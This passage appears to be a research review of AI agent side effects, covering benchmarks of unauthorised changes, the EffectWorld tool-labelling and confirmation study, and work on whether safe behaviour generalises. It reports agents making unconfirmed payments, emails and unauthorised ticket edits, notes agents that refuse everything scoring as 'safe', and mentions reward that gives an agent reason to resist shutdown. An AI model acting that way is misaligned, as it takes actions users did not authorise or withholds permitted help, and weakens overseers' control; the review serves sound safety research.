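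*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents make changes that the user hasn't authorised. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each has a list of authorised changes. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made a change outside the list in 15.2% of runs. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer might also comment on a linked internal ticket. Many violations came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked for clarification first. On the other tasks, 4.1% of runs that achieved the goal also included an unauthorised change.

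The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how often an agent exceeds its authority. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, 2026) tested the programming agent Claude Code on matched pairs of harmless tasks. The agent never exceeded its authority when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but did so in 17.1% of cases when the prompt didn't.

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small models to use tools carefully, then tested them on tools absent from training. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for managing contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list.

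### Four labels for tools

Each tool in EffectWorld has one of four labels, and each label implies a rule:

| Label | What the tool does | Office examples | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer from its inputs alone | Turning "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it for a value you already know |
| Read | Looks at stored data without changing it | Finding events, listing emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
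| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Creating or moving an event | Read the data before changing it |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Deleting an event, sending an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Whether a tool call counts as write or destructive depends on its consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it.

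The designer also declares whether each tool is *idempotent*, meaning that repeating the same call has no further effect. Moving a meeting to 3 p.m. is idempotent, but sending an email is not. Finally, each tool has a *footprint*, a list of the data it reads and writes.

### Checking a trace by replay

A *trace* is the record of an agent's calls and messages. A program checks a trace by rerunning its calls on a fresh copy of the starting data. It looks for destructive calls the user did not confirm, repeated calls that should have happened only once, and changes to data the agent had not read.

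Suppose a user asks an agent to move Friday's budget meeting to 3 p.m. and let Dana know:

| Call | Label | Footprint | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn "Friday" into a date | Pure | None | Allowed |
| Find events on that date | Read | Reads events | Allowed |
| Move event 12 to 3 p.m. | Write | Reads and writes event 12 | Allowed, because the agent has read event 12 |
| Email Dana | Destructive | Adds to the mailbox | Violation: the user did not confirm |
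| Send the same email again | Destructive | Adds to the mailbox | Violations: no confirmation, and a repeated email |

The agent should have described the email, waited for the user to agree, and then sent it once. The labels and the order of the calls determine the verdicts, so no person or second language model has to judge the trace.

The task required the first email, so it isn't a side effect in the usual sense. The confirmation rule covers every irreversible act, whether or not the user asked for it. A separate check detects side effects by comparing the final data with the goal. A task fails this check if anything else changed, for example if the agent moved the wrong meeting.

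The confirmation check is also easy to satisfy, because the user in these experiments is a short program that approves every proposal it recognises, even one to email the wrong person. A confirmed call therefore shows only that the agent asked, not that the action was right.

### Training on worked solutions

A program generates each task together with an efficient solution that obeys the rules. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B on 5,976 of these solutions, covering about 3,000 tasks, and about 15,000 public examples of tool use. They used supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to produce the example responses. They trained only an *adapter*, a set of 26 million added parameters, and left the original model unchanged. The prompt stated the rules in words, but in the main version the model did not receive the labels.

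A task counted as a success only if the agent reached the goal, changed nothing else and broke no safety rules. On familiar kinds of task, the success rate rose from 53% to 99%. On a harder set, which included unseen kinds of task and some irrelevant tools, it rose from 52% to 81%. In an online shop whose 17 tools never appeared in training, it rose from 74% to 83%.

The harder set mixed nine familiar kinds of task with eight new ones, and almost all of the gain came from the familiar kinds. Average success rose from 46.3% to 99.3% on those, but only from 57.3% to 59.7% on the new ones. Some results got worse after training. When a user asked for a reply to someone who had never written, the share of requests handled correctly fell from 74.5% to 19.1%. When two contacts had the same first name, neither the untrained nor the trained model ever checked with the user which one was meant.

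### Skill and caution in an unseen shop

The shop is a better test of transfer. Its tools share no names, inputs or types of data with the office tools, but the same rules apply. An agent should confirm before placing an order, just as it should before deleting an event.

The trained model's efficiency carried over to the shop, where it wrote 121 tokens (words or parts of words) per task instead of 336 and made fewer unnecessary tool calls.

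The model's caution carried over only partly from the office to the shop. In the office, training had cut unconfirmed destructive calls from 94 in 498 tasks to almost none. In the shop's 547 tasks, unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 before training to 24 after it, and the share of tasks with unintended changes rose from 2.2% to 7.7%. The trained model still handled 86% of refunds for delivered orders correctly, which required it to ask first.

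The worst case was buying, where the untrained model succeeded in 75% of tasks and the trained versions in only 21% to 39%. Each trained version paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks, and some paid again when the user complained about the wording of an answer. The trained versions also tended to change a delivery address without reading the order first. Overall success still rose because the model improved on other tasks. Slutzky and colleagues found a similar gap when a language model handled customer records.

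The choice of public examples also mattered. An earlier mix contained many examples of models refusing to use tools. After the model was trained on that mix, it made unintended changes in only 0.7% of shop tasks, but it made 37 destructive calls without confirmation.

Kovalenko and Redchych repeated the main training on three other small models. Unconfirmed calls in the shop rose from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39. These increases are harder to interpret than Qwen3-4B's loss of caution, because the three models completed at most 14% of the shop tasks before training and so had few chances to buy anything, while Qwen3-4B could already use the shop.

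### Showing the labels to the model

Kovalenko and Redchych concluded that the model had linked asking for confirmation to the names of the office tools. For example, it had learned to ask before calling the tool that deletes events, but not before destructive calls in general.

To weaken this link, they trained another version with each tool's label written into its description. They also gave the office tools alternative names in a third of the office traces. In the shop, unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, and the share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%.

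This is weak support for their explanation. The version changed the labels and the names together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. The improvement may also be due to chance. When the researchers retrained a different version with a new random seed, it made 53 unconfirmed calls, up from 16 in the first run.

The untrained model was more careful than the fine-tuned one even without labels, so a model doesn't need labels to ask before spending money. Fine-tuning may have weakened a general habit the model already had. The researchers thought that renaming tools in a third of the traces was too little, and suggested renaming every tool in every trace. Testing the untrained model with the labels in view would also show what the labels contribute without fine-tuning.

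### Penalising bad calls

Kovalenko and Redchych also tried something closer to a penalty. They paired good responses with bad ones, such as deleting an event at the point where the agent should have asked. One method, *unlikelihood training*, adds a loss for each bad response:

$$L = L_{\text{good}} + \lambda \left( -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log(1 - p_t) \right)$$

The first term falls as the good response becomes more likely. In the second term, n is the number of tokens in the bad part of the other response, and p_t is the probability the model gives to token t. A bad token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11. The strength λ was 0.3. Another method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains the model to favour the good response over the bad one.

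Both methods started from the model trained on worked solutions and ran for 300 more steps. For comparison, the researchers gave another copy 300 more steps of ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the results in the shop.

| Training | Task success | Unconfirmed destructive calls | Tasks with unintended changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 7 | 2.2% |
| Worked solutions | 82.6% | 24 | 7.7% |
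| Worked solutions, labels shown, some tools renamed | 83.9% | 19 | 5.3% |
| Worked solutions, 300 more steps | 83.7% | 24 | 5.9% |
| Unlikelihood | 62.9% | 16 | 20.7% |
| DPO | 67.1% | 5 | 1.5% |

DPO produced the most careful agent, but its task success was 16.6 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Unlikelihood training reduced unconfirmed calls but more than tripled the share of tasks with unintended changes.

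Some of the losses came from penalties that spread to the wrong actions. In the office setting, the bad responses included completing several tasks one at a time when a single call would have been enough. After unlikelihood training, success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

These results don't rule out a penalty limited to side effects. Only three of the 18 kinds of mistake in the pairs concerned safety, while the rest included wasteful calls, wrong inputs and needless refusals. Kovalenko and Redchych did not train on the safety mistakes alone.

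### A test with emulated tools

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found more durable caution. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model imitates the tools and another rates the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medication without giving the amount. Before safety training, an agent guessed a dose and changed the order, but afterwards it asked for the dose.

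Plaut trained four models with DPO on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, using a different judge from the one that scored the training examples. Safety improved considerably on the held-out tasks. Plaut then trained these models for helpfulness alone, and they kept an average of 84% of their safety gain over models trained only for helpfulness. For example, if the helpfulness-only models scored 1.5 for safety and the safety-trained models scored 2.5, models trained for safety and then helpfulness would score 2.34.

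The new tasks may have resembled the old ones more than the shop resembled the office. Plaut randomly split the tasks, not the tools, so a held-out task could use a tool seen in training. The judges also rated likely risk instead of counting unintended changes.

Across all training methods, models that became safer tended to become less helpful. An agent that refuses everything typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, so you can't tell from the safety score alone whether an agent has good judgement or is just passive, as with the safe agent in SafeLife. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, which would make the safety gains look more durable than they were.

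### Adapters, labels and separate penalties

EffectWorld shares the aim Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, which was to learn careful conduct on some tasks and use it on others. Its adapter is a separate set of parameters, as they wanted, but it contains both the skill of using tools and the habit of asking first, so a designer can't keep one and discard the other. Kovalenko and Redchych transferred the whole trained policy to the shop, without a separate penalty.

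The hand-written replay checks carried over more easily, and worked in the shop without any training once someone had labelled its tools. The researchers suggested using the checks as a reward in reinforcement learning, but did not try it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes training with a comparable hand-written penalty, which is largest when an agent uses a high-risk tool before trying ordinary ones. Designers can also enforce rules outside the model, as in *POLAR* (2026), which blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

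Labels are assigned to tools, but whether a change is a side effect depends on the task. Deleting an event is labelled destructive whether or not the user wanted it gone. EffectWorld leaves the user to judge whether the change is wanted, by requiring approval for each destructive call. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a prompt requiring confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but lowered the share of goals they achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points.

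In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) trained a safety module that revises an agent's reasoning just before it acts and leaves the agent itself unchanged. Across ten combinations of models and agent software, agents with the module completed on average 18.2 percentage points more of the authorised tasks that looked risky, and blocked 5.4 points more of the unauthorised actions that looked routine. The module is separate from the agent, as the 2016 paper suggested, but it edits the agent's reasoning instead of adding a penalty to its reward.

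## Whether safe behaviour is harder to generalise than task skill

After training, Kovalenko and Redchych's model used an unfamiliar shop more efficiently, but it didn't always ask before spending money. In May 2026, Slutzky and colleagues argued that training methods only partly explain gaps like this. In their view, how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it most directly, so an agent will find the safe method harder to work out for a task it has never seen.

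The result from Slutzky and colleagues seems to count against the 2016 conjecture that side effects are more similar across tasks than goals are. But they transferred a whole policy to new tasks, while the 2016 proposal was to transfer a penalty and train a new policy under it.

### Two kinds of safety

In each experiment, a *student* learned to imitate a *teacher*. One teacher did its tasks safely, and the other ignored safety. The student received a task description as input, trained on some tasks, and then had to do others without further training.

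Slutzky and colleagues considered two kinds of safety:

- *Avoiding banned states.* The agent must stay out of certain states, and these are the same for every task.
- *Coping with disturbances.* The agent must do well even when something interferes in the worst possible way, within a limit.

An agent that breaks a vase has caused a side effect, whereas a gust of wind is a disturbance the agent didn't cause. Results about disturbances are therefore weaker evidence about the 2016 suggestion that a learned side-effect penalty could carry over from one task to another.

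For physical systems, the researchers measured how far the student's commands û were from the teacher's commands u*:

$$\text{error} = \text{average of } \frac{\|\hat{u} - u^*\|^2}{\|u^*\|^2}$$

A perfect student scores 0%, and a student that always gives a command of zero scores 100%.

### How sharply the best controller changes

Suppose a cart is meant to stay on a painted line. Its distance from the line is x, the steering command is u, and w is a push from outside:

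$$x_{t+1} = 0.25\,x_t + 0.5\,u_t + w_t$$

The loss at each step is qx² + u², where x is the distance from the line and u is the steering. The number q, between 0 and 1, defines the task by setting how much being off the line matters compared with the effort of steering. The best controller steers back in proportion to the distance, u = −kx, so the designer only has to find the *gain* k.

An ordinary controller minimises the expected total cost and makes no special provision for the worst pushes. A robust controller minimises the worst possible ratio of total cost to the total squared size of the pushes. Solving both problems for two tasks gives these gains:

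| Task q | Ordinary gain | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 0.068 | 0.400 |

The same change of task alters the robust gain about six times as much as the ordinary gain. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input, which for a curve is its steepest slope. Over all tasks from 0 to 1, this constant is 0.13 for the ordinary gain and 0.67 for the robust gain, about five times as large. When the constant is small, the right answer for one task is nearly right for similar tasks, which should help a student to generalise.

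Slutzky and colleagues proved a general version of this comparison. The state and the command become lists of numbers, and matrices replace the numbers in the cart's equation:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t$$

The task is a matrix Q that weighs deviations, and a fixed matrix R weighs effort. K_safe(Q) and K_unsafe(Q) are the best robust and ordinary controllers for that task. Then

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\left(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\right)}\;\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

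Lip is the Lipschitz constant, and ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any list of numbers. The factor α, between 0 and 1, is highest when steering affects the longest-lasting deviations most strongly and with the least effort. For the cart, α is 1 and the fraction is 1.33, so the theorem guarantees that the robust controller is at least a third steeper than the ordinary one. It is actually five times as steep.

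The theorem has three conditions:

- Without any steering, deviations must die away quickly. For the cart's values of B and R, ‖A‖ has to be below 0.36, and the cart's is 0.25.
- The matrices A, B, D and R must be symmetric and *commute*, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The system then splits into separate one-dimensional systems like the cart.
- In at least one of the directions that determine α, deviations must partly persist from one step to the next, and pushes must have some effect.

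The proof combines an upper bound on the ordinary controller's steepness with a lower bound on the robust controller's. The lower bound comes from solving the one-dimensional problem exactly.

The fraction can be as large as one likes if ‖A‖ is small enough, but a large fraction doesn't necessarily mean that the robust controller is steep. If only 0.05 of the cart's deviation remained after each step, instead of 0.25, the robust controller would be 21 times as steep as the ordinary one, but its Lipschitz constant would fall from 0.67 to 0.53. The ratio rises because the ordinary controller needs to make almost no correction. For other systems the fraction is below 1, and the theorem doesn't establish which controller is steeper. Slutzky and colleagues also estimated the ratio in 90 trials with random systems that didn't have to meet the theorem's conditions, and found it consistently above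 1.

A steep function isn't necessarily hard to learn. The cart's robust gain is exactly two thirds of q until q reaches 0.75, so a student that fitted a straight line would need only two examples to learn it over that range. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledged that the Lipschitz constant is only a stand-in for difficulty in generalising, and their experiments measured that difficulty more directly.

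### Linear systems, a drone and customer records

The first experiment used random linear systems with worst-case disturbances, as in the theorem. In one version, a neural network learned to produce the whole controller for a given task. In the other, it was given only examples of states and the teacher's commands. The researchers held out a fifth of the tasks for testing. The table gives the results for states described by 15 or 20 numbers.

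| What the student learned | Number of tasks | Teacher | Error, training tasks | Error, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers, 15 numbers | 180,000 | Safe | 0.33% | 13.6% |
| | | Unsafe | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| Controllers, 20 numbers | 320,000 | Safe | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| | | Unsafe | 0.46% | 0.47% |
| Commands, 15 numbers | 2,250 | Safe | 0.03% | 39.0% |
| | | Unsafe | 0.02% | 0.50% |
| Commands, 20 numbers | 4,000 | Safe | 0.01% | 55.5% |
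| | | Unsafe | 0.03% | 1.1% |

These differences are very large. In the last case, the safe teacher's student copied it almost perfectly on familiar tasks, but on new ones its error was more than half that of a student that never steered. With whole controllers and 20 numbers, the safe teacher was also somewhat harder to imitate on the training tasks, so the change of task doesn't explain all of that difference.

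In the second experiment, a simulated four-rotor drone had two seconds to fly towards a target. Each target position was a separate task, with 30 for training the student and ten for testing it. One safe teacher had to avoid 25 forbidden cubes, and another had to withstand pushes of up to 20% of the drone's weight. The researchers kept only the runs in which both the safe and the unsafe students had learned their training examples almost exactly. On new targets, the students of safe teachers were considerably less accurate than the students of unsafe teachers.

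The third experiment used a language-model agent in software for managing customer records. The 30 tasks involved creating or updating records, such as adding an account with a name, phone number and state. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which worked once with seven safety rules in its prompt and once without them. One rule required it to notify the user before saving personal data, and another required a warning before it entered a phone number that didn't have ten digits.

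The student was LLaMA-3.2, a small Meta model with about a billion parameters. It was trained on seven worked examples of each of 24 tasks and was never given the rules. The table shows how often its next action differed from the teacher's, averaged over eight runs.

| Teacher | New examples of training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

The safe and unsafe teachers' students did about equally well on familiar tasks. On new kinds of task, the unsafe teacher's student did nearly as well as on familiar ones, but the safe teacher's student did clearly worse.

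### Copying the teacher and staying safe

A student model can fail to imitate its teacher without causing an accident. In the customer-records experiment, an action counted as correct only if its text matched the teacher's exactly. Most actions were clicks and form entries, but the student had to write warnings in its own words, so a correct warning that was worded differently from the teacher's would have been marked wrong.

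Differences in wording could explain much of the gap between the two students' errors. The safe teacher's examples contained 2,673 actions and the unsafe teacher's 2,349, so about 12% of the safe teacher's actions were added for safety. Its student's error on held-out tasks was only 9 percentage points higher than the other student's. If most of the added actions were warnings, and the student often worded them differently for an unfamiliar type of record, that alone might produce a gap of this size. The researchers had a program that checked whether a sequence of actions obeyed the rules. Running it on the students' attempts would show how many warnings they missed rather than reworded.

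The linear experiment has a similar weakness. Several controllers can be equally robust for the same task, because the worst case depends only on the direction in which the system is most vulnerable. Slutzky and colleagues used one of these controllers as the teacher, so a student that learned a different one would have a large error even though it was just as robust.

A low imitation error can also make a student look safer than it is. A drone that follows the teacher's path to within a few centimetres may still clip the corner of a cube. The experiments therefore give good evidence that safe behaviour is harder to copy on new tasks, but they don't show how much more often the students would cause harm.

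### One penalty and many routes

Suppose a robot has to reach a target 10 metres ahead, and a table 2 metres wide stands halfway along, directly in front of it. If the robot's own width is ignored, its shortest routes are as follows:

| Target | Halfway point without the table | Halfway point with the table |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm left of centre | 5 cm left | 1 m left |
| 10 cm right of centre | 5 cm right | 1 m right |

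Moving the target by 20 centimetres moves the halfway point of the robot's route by 10 centimetres when there is no table, but by 2 metres when there is, because the robot has to go around the other side. A student that learned the safe route to one target and adjusted it slightly for the other would hit the table, even though a penalty for hitting the table is the same in both tasks.

The drone's forbidden cubes also stay in place whatever the target, so the side effects are identical across tasks. The 2016 conjecture therefore holds in this experiment by design. Safe behaviour still generalised less well than task skill, so similar side effects don't guarantee similar safe policies.

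That is an argument for transferring the penalty separately, as Amodei and colleagues proposed. Slutzky and colleagues tested something closer to transferring everything the agent has learned, and it did badly.

The way the researchers made their safe teachers also favours a separate component. The drone that avoided cubes learned from its distance to the target plus a penalty, which was 2,000 inside a cube and fell steeply outside it. The researchers used the same penalty for all 40 of its training targets. GPT-5.2 likewise used the same seven rules in every task, but this is weaker evidence that the rules suit any task, because the researchers kept only the 30 tasks on which both versions of the teacher had succeeded every time.

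The students received neither of these fixed components. The drone's student received its own state and the target's position, but had to infer the cubes' positions from the teacher's flights. LLaMA-3.2 had to infer the rules from the teacher's actions. A student given the penalty or the rules might have done better, as Qu's programming agent did.

### Learning the penalty and training under it

People wrote the penalty and the rules in these experiments. Under the 2016 proposal, a program would have to learn them, and it could make mistakes in generalising. For example, a program learning from the teacher's flights might miss a cube or forbid an empty space. Similarly, the rules that Baert and colleagues learned from one task fit another poorly. Transferring a penalty to a new task avoids having to learn how every safe route depends on its target, but learning the penalty still requires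 enough varied tasks, as Glazer and colleagues found.

Even with a correct penalty, an agent has to train under it to learn a safe policy, and this can be hard. The drone that avoided cubes needed up to 1,000 rounds of training to do about as well as the unsafe teacher did after 200. The researchers also had to introduce the penalty gradually, leaving it out for the first 50 rounds so that the drone could learn to fly, then raising it in steps to 20, 200 and 2,000. The drone trained in a simulator, where flying into a cube does no damage.

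Many agents can't train for each task. A language-model agent, for example, gets its task in a prompt and has to start at once. Slutzky and colleagues were concerned with such agents, for which the transfer of a whole policy is the more relevant test. A transferred penalty would help such an agent only if the agent could use it while working, for instance to compare actions before choosing one.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested a separate safety component in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated agents recommended insulin doses and meals to people with diabetes. The agents were trained with eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, but often broke those limits with patients who weren't included in training. Two patients can react quite differently to the same dose, although low blood sugar is dangerous for both.

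The researchers left the agents' policies unchanged and added a *shield*, which does the following before each recommendation:

1. It takes the insulin doses that the policy rates most highly and pairs each one with every possible size of meal.
2. A learned model predicts the patient's blood sugar after each combination.
3. If a prediction goes too low or too high, the shield lowers the score of that combination.
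4. The agent chooses using the adjusted scores, so a risky action becomes less likely but remains possible.

The model adapts to a new patient without retraining. It has learned several patterns of how blood sugar changes and combines them to best fit the patient's recent readings. With two of the stronger algorithms, the shield increased patients' time in the healthy range by 13% to 14%.

This supports keeping the definition of harm separate from the policy, and it avoids having to train a new policy. Kwon and colleagues pointed out that methods that adapt a policy to each new task often need a lot of interaction and may break safety limits while they learn. Training a new policy under a transferred penalty has the same problem when there is no good simulator.

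The shield still differs considerably from the 2016 suggestion, since the agent's goal stayed the same when the patients changed. The researchers also set the limits by hand. They placed the lower one at 80 milligrams per decilitre, above the clinical limit of 70, to allow for prediction errors. The learned part predicts what will happen but contains no information about what is harmful, so it is more like the dynamics model that Amodei and colleagues cited as a precedent than the penalty they proposed. A similar shield for a household robot would need an equally good model of how the robot's actions affect vases, as well as a definition of damage.

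### When no fixed penalty will do

A separate penalty is least helpful for coping with disturbances. Suppose the cart's designer keeps the ordinary controller and tries to make it robust by adding a penalty of βx² for being off the line. When q is 0.3, β has to be about 2.3 to produce the robust gain of 0.2, and when q is 0.6, it has to be 15.2 to produce the robust gain of 0.4. A penalty tuned on one task would therefore be wrong by a factor of almost seven on the other. Lindner and colleagues similarly concluded that a single added penalty can't always represent shared constraints.

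The cart's designer could instead carry over a description of the pushes and train a new controller against them. Slutzky and colleagues did much the same for their wind-resistant drone by training a second network to push it in the most damaging direction. But this approach transfers knowledge about the surroundings rather than a penalty.

For banned states, the remaining question is whether an agent can learn the penalty on some tasks and then train successfully under it on others. Slutzky and colleagues instead recommended looking for ways to represent tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relation between them. No published reply seems to have tested the separate penalty either, although the drone experiment has most of what such a test would need.

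A researcher could learn a penalty from the teacher's flights to the 30 training targets, then use it to train a new policy for each of the ten held-out targets. If these policies entered a cube less often than the students that imitated the teacher directly, that would show that the penalty transfers better than the policy. A third group, trained on the same ten targets with the true penalty, would distinguish mistakes in the learned penalty from difficulties in training with any penalty.

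## Why few researchers took up the suggestion

The lack of a test of a separate penalty is typical of research since 2016, which has rarely addressed the suggestion directly. A direct response would train something on some tasks to discourage side effects, then test it on others. SARL, which reused a safe agent in SafeLife, is the only known paper that both does this and cites the 2016 proposal.

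That count is uncertain. A search of the preprint server arXiv for follow-ups returned the 2016 paper itself, the future-task paper by Krakovna and colleagues, and the 2021 paper on impact regularizers by Lindner and colleagues. The search missed SARL, so it probably missed other papers too. A firm count would require using a citation index to find and check every paper that cites the 2016 proposal or SARL.

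Even SARL may not have started from the suggestion. In their introduction, Miret and colleagues cited the 2016 paper for identifying side effects as a problem and distinguishing them from safe exploration, but did not mention its idea of learning a penalty over many tasks. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, a safe agent that can move between tasks was new.

Lindner and colleagues credited the 2016 paper with discussing impact regularizers, then reviewed later methods, including hand-written penalties, a learned measure of how hard changes are to reverse, and several ways of learning from people. They did not describe any method that learns a penalty on some tasks for use on others, or propose one for future research.

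### Similar work under other names

Some of the missing research may exist in another field. In *safe reinforcement learning*, agents have to limit costs such as collisions, and several researchers there have moved learned knowledge about safety between tasks. Citations connect this field only loosely with research on side effects:

| Paper | Cites the 2016 paper | Tests a learned component on a new task |
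|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | No |
| Miret and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020 | No | Yes |
| Lindner and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | No experiments |
| Kim and colleagues, 2023 | No | No, only on the ten training tasks |

Kim and colleagues also did not cite the main papers on side-effect penalties. Five papers are too few to represent two fields, but they suggest that the fields developed similar ideas with little contact.

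*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) describes agents that learned a sequence of tasks while trying to avoid failures. It builds on successor features, a 2016 method that separates an environment's dynamics from its rewards. The researchers used a grid of four rooms, a simulated arm and a set of robot navigation tasks, and tested the arm on eight further tasks. They separately counted the rewards that agents collected in safe and unsafe regions. Unsafe regions also contained rewards, so an agent sometimes had to give up reward to stay safe, as a robot does when it walks around a vase. One comparison method without transfer needed about 350,000 steps to learn a safe policy for the arm.

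Mani and colleagues ran a comparison that the safety-critic experiment lacked. They started two agents with a policy from the earlier button-pressing task, but gave only one of them the frozen safety predictor. That agent learned the new task from considerably less experience. Letting the predictor keep learning improved the results further. The predictor therefore helped beyond any caution already present in the old policy.

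This line of research was still active in 2026. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a teacher policy helps a car learn to change lanes in new conditions. The teacher intervenes when the immediate safety cost exceeds a threshold. As the learner's recent safety record improves, the program adjusts the threshold so that the teacher intervenes less.

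In most of this work, however, the designer has already decided what counts as unsafe, and the agent often still receives a safety signal on the new task. Research on side effects studies harms that the designer did not specify. Miret and colleagues made this distinction when they contrasted side effects with obstacles and clearly defined failures.

The fields are closer mathematically than their citations suggest. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that a penalty can stand in for a constraint. Let J(π, R) be the expected total task reward under policy π, J(π, C) the expected total cost of its side effects, and d the highest acceptable cost. The two problems are

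$$\max_\pi J(\pi,R)\ \text{ subject to }\ J(\pi,C)\le d \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\pi\big[J(\pi,R)-\lambda J(\pi,C)\big]$$

A constraint and a penalty lead to the same solution when the penalty strength λ is right. A designer who finds it easier to choose a limit than a strength can set the limit d and let a program search for λ, as Kim and colleagues did separately for each task. This may have made constraints more attractive than penalties. David Lindner, first author of the 2021 paper, later led the 2023 study that learned shared constraints from demonstrations with unknown rewards.

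Research under other names therefore covers part of the suggestion. Researchers transferred learned predictors, policies and constraints, but they seldom learned from one set of tasks which side effects are harmful and then used that knowledge on another set. Glazer and colleagues came close with their shared reward, but it covered a robot arm's speed and command size, not damage.

### Unsolved problems with hand-written penalties

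No researcher appears to have published a reason for not pursuing the 2016 suggestion. The technical problems and changes of research topic are documented, but we can only infer that they influenced that choice.

One likely reason is that hand-written penalties had enough problems to occupy the few people working on them. Lindner and colleagues found unsolved problems in all three parts of these penalties: the baseline, the measure of deviation and the penalty strength.

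For the baseline, Lindner and colleagues considered Krakovna and colleagues' remedy for offsetting, which was to keep rewarding the agent while its task stays complete. They objected that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore other damage. Some tasks also have no clear moment of completion, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

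They illustrated the problem of measurement with a chemical plant. An agent controls production and receives a penalty for the mass of waste the plant releases. Suppose two reactions each earn 10 a day, but one releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste and the other 5 tonnes of oxygen.

| Choice | Total with a penalty of λ per tonne of waste | Total with a penalty of 3 per tonne of toxic waste |
|---|---|---|
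| Toxic reaction | 10 − 2λ | 4 |
| Oxygen reaction | 10 − 5λ | 10 |
| Shut the plant | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty on mass, the toxic reaction scores higher than the harmless oxygen reaction at every positive λ, and the agent shuts down the plant once λ exceeds 5. Increasing λ never makes the agent choose the oxygen reaction, because the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful waste from harmless waste.

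Delayed effects are another difficulty. A penalty can account for them by simulating what would happen after an action, but some versions assume that the agent then does nothing. These versions would penalize a jump as if the agent could not prepare for the landing. Better prediction does not necessarily help, because where small actions have large consequences, an agent that foresees them accurately may face a high penalty for every action.

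Lindner and colleagues cited an earlier warning by Armstrong and Levinstein that the range of useful penalty strengths can be very small and hard to find safely.

Schimpf and Fluri, working at the AI Safety Camp research programme, compiled a similarly long list of open problems. They argued that a method for real use should offer safety guarantees before the agent first acts, work when the agent can't observe everything, and allow large effects when necessary. In their analysis, none of the three methods they considered (relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task method) met all of these requirements. They also noted that the evidence for relative reachability and the future-task method came from a few small environments.

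These problems explain why researchers would keep working on the formula, but they are also reasons to learn the penalty. In the chemical plant, a penalty learned from information about toxicity would lead the agent to choose oxygen. A penalty carried over from earlier tasks might also shorten the warm-up period that Schimpf and Fluri objected to. However, researchers would still have to choose the penalty's strength, and a learned penalty that measures change would still need a baseline.

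### Labels, scores and missing tests

A second obstacle was that the SafeLife benchmark already supplied a measure of side effects. It provided a side-effect signal during training and a separate score afterwards, so researchers could run experiments without asking anyone which changes were harmful. This was convenient, but it also removed much of the need to learn a definition of harm.

A shortage of labels is a weak explanation for the lack of transfer experiments, because reusing a penalty reduces the need for labels. Miret and colleagues listed this as an advantage of SARL. Saisubramanian and colleagues obtained useful penalties from a few hundred simulated responses, and could have tried one on a second task without collecting more labels. The shortage probably mattered more in realistic settings than in small experiments.

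The lack of a standard transfer test seems more important. *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments*, an account of early runs from Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training, reports separate scores for building, removing and navigating that are not directly comparable. The agent was tested on new boards, but no separate score measured whether it could learn to avoid damage on one task and use that knowledge on another.

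Single tasks were also far from solved. After 6 million training steps, the building agent earned only about 30% of the available reward and took around 800 steps per board. The removing and navigating agents finished their tasks reliably, but the navigating agent caused the most side effects. Many agents scored below zero overall, which is worse than doing nothing. Researchers trying to improve these results had plenty of work to do on single tasks before they reached transfer.

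Weights & Biases ended with nine suggestions for further work, the eighth of which included generalising across tasks. An earlier suggestion was to penalise side effects robustly across tasks, with attainable utility preservation and relative reachability as examples. The benchmark's organisers evidently recognised the problem of new tasks, but the penalties they gave as examples were both hand-written formulas that others had already developed.

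The SafeLife benchmark scored its tasks separately, and generalising across them remained future work. It is reasonable to infer that this discouraged other researchers, because a team that reused a penalty successfully would have had no established result to beat. Transfer experiments were still possible, since Miret and colleagues ran theirs with the benchmark's existing tasks.

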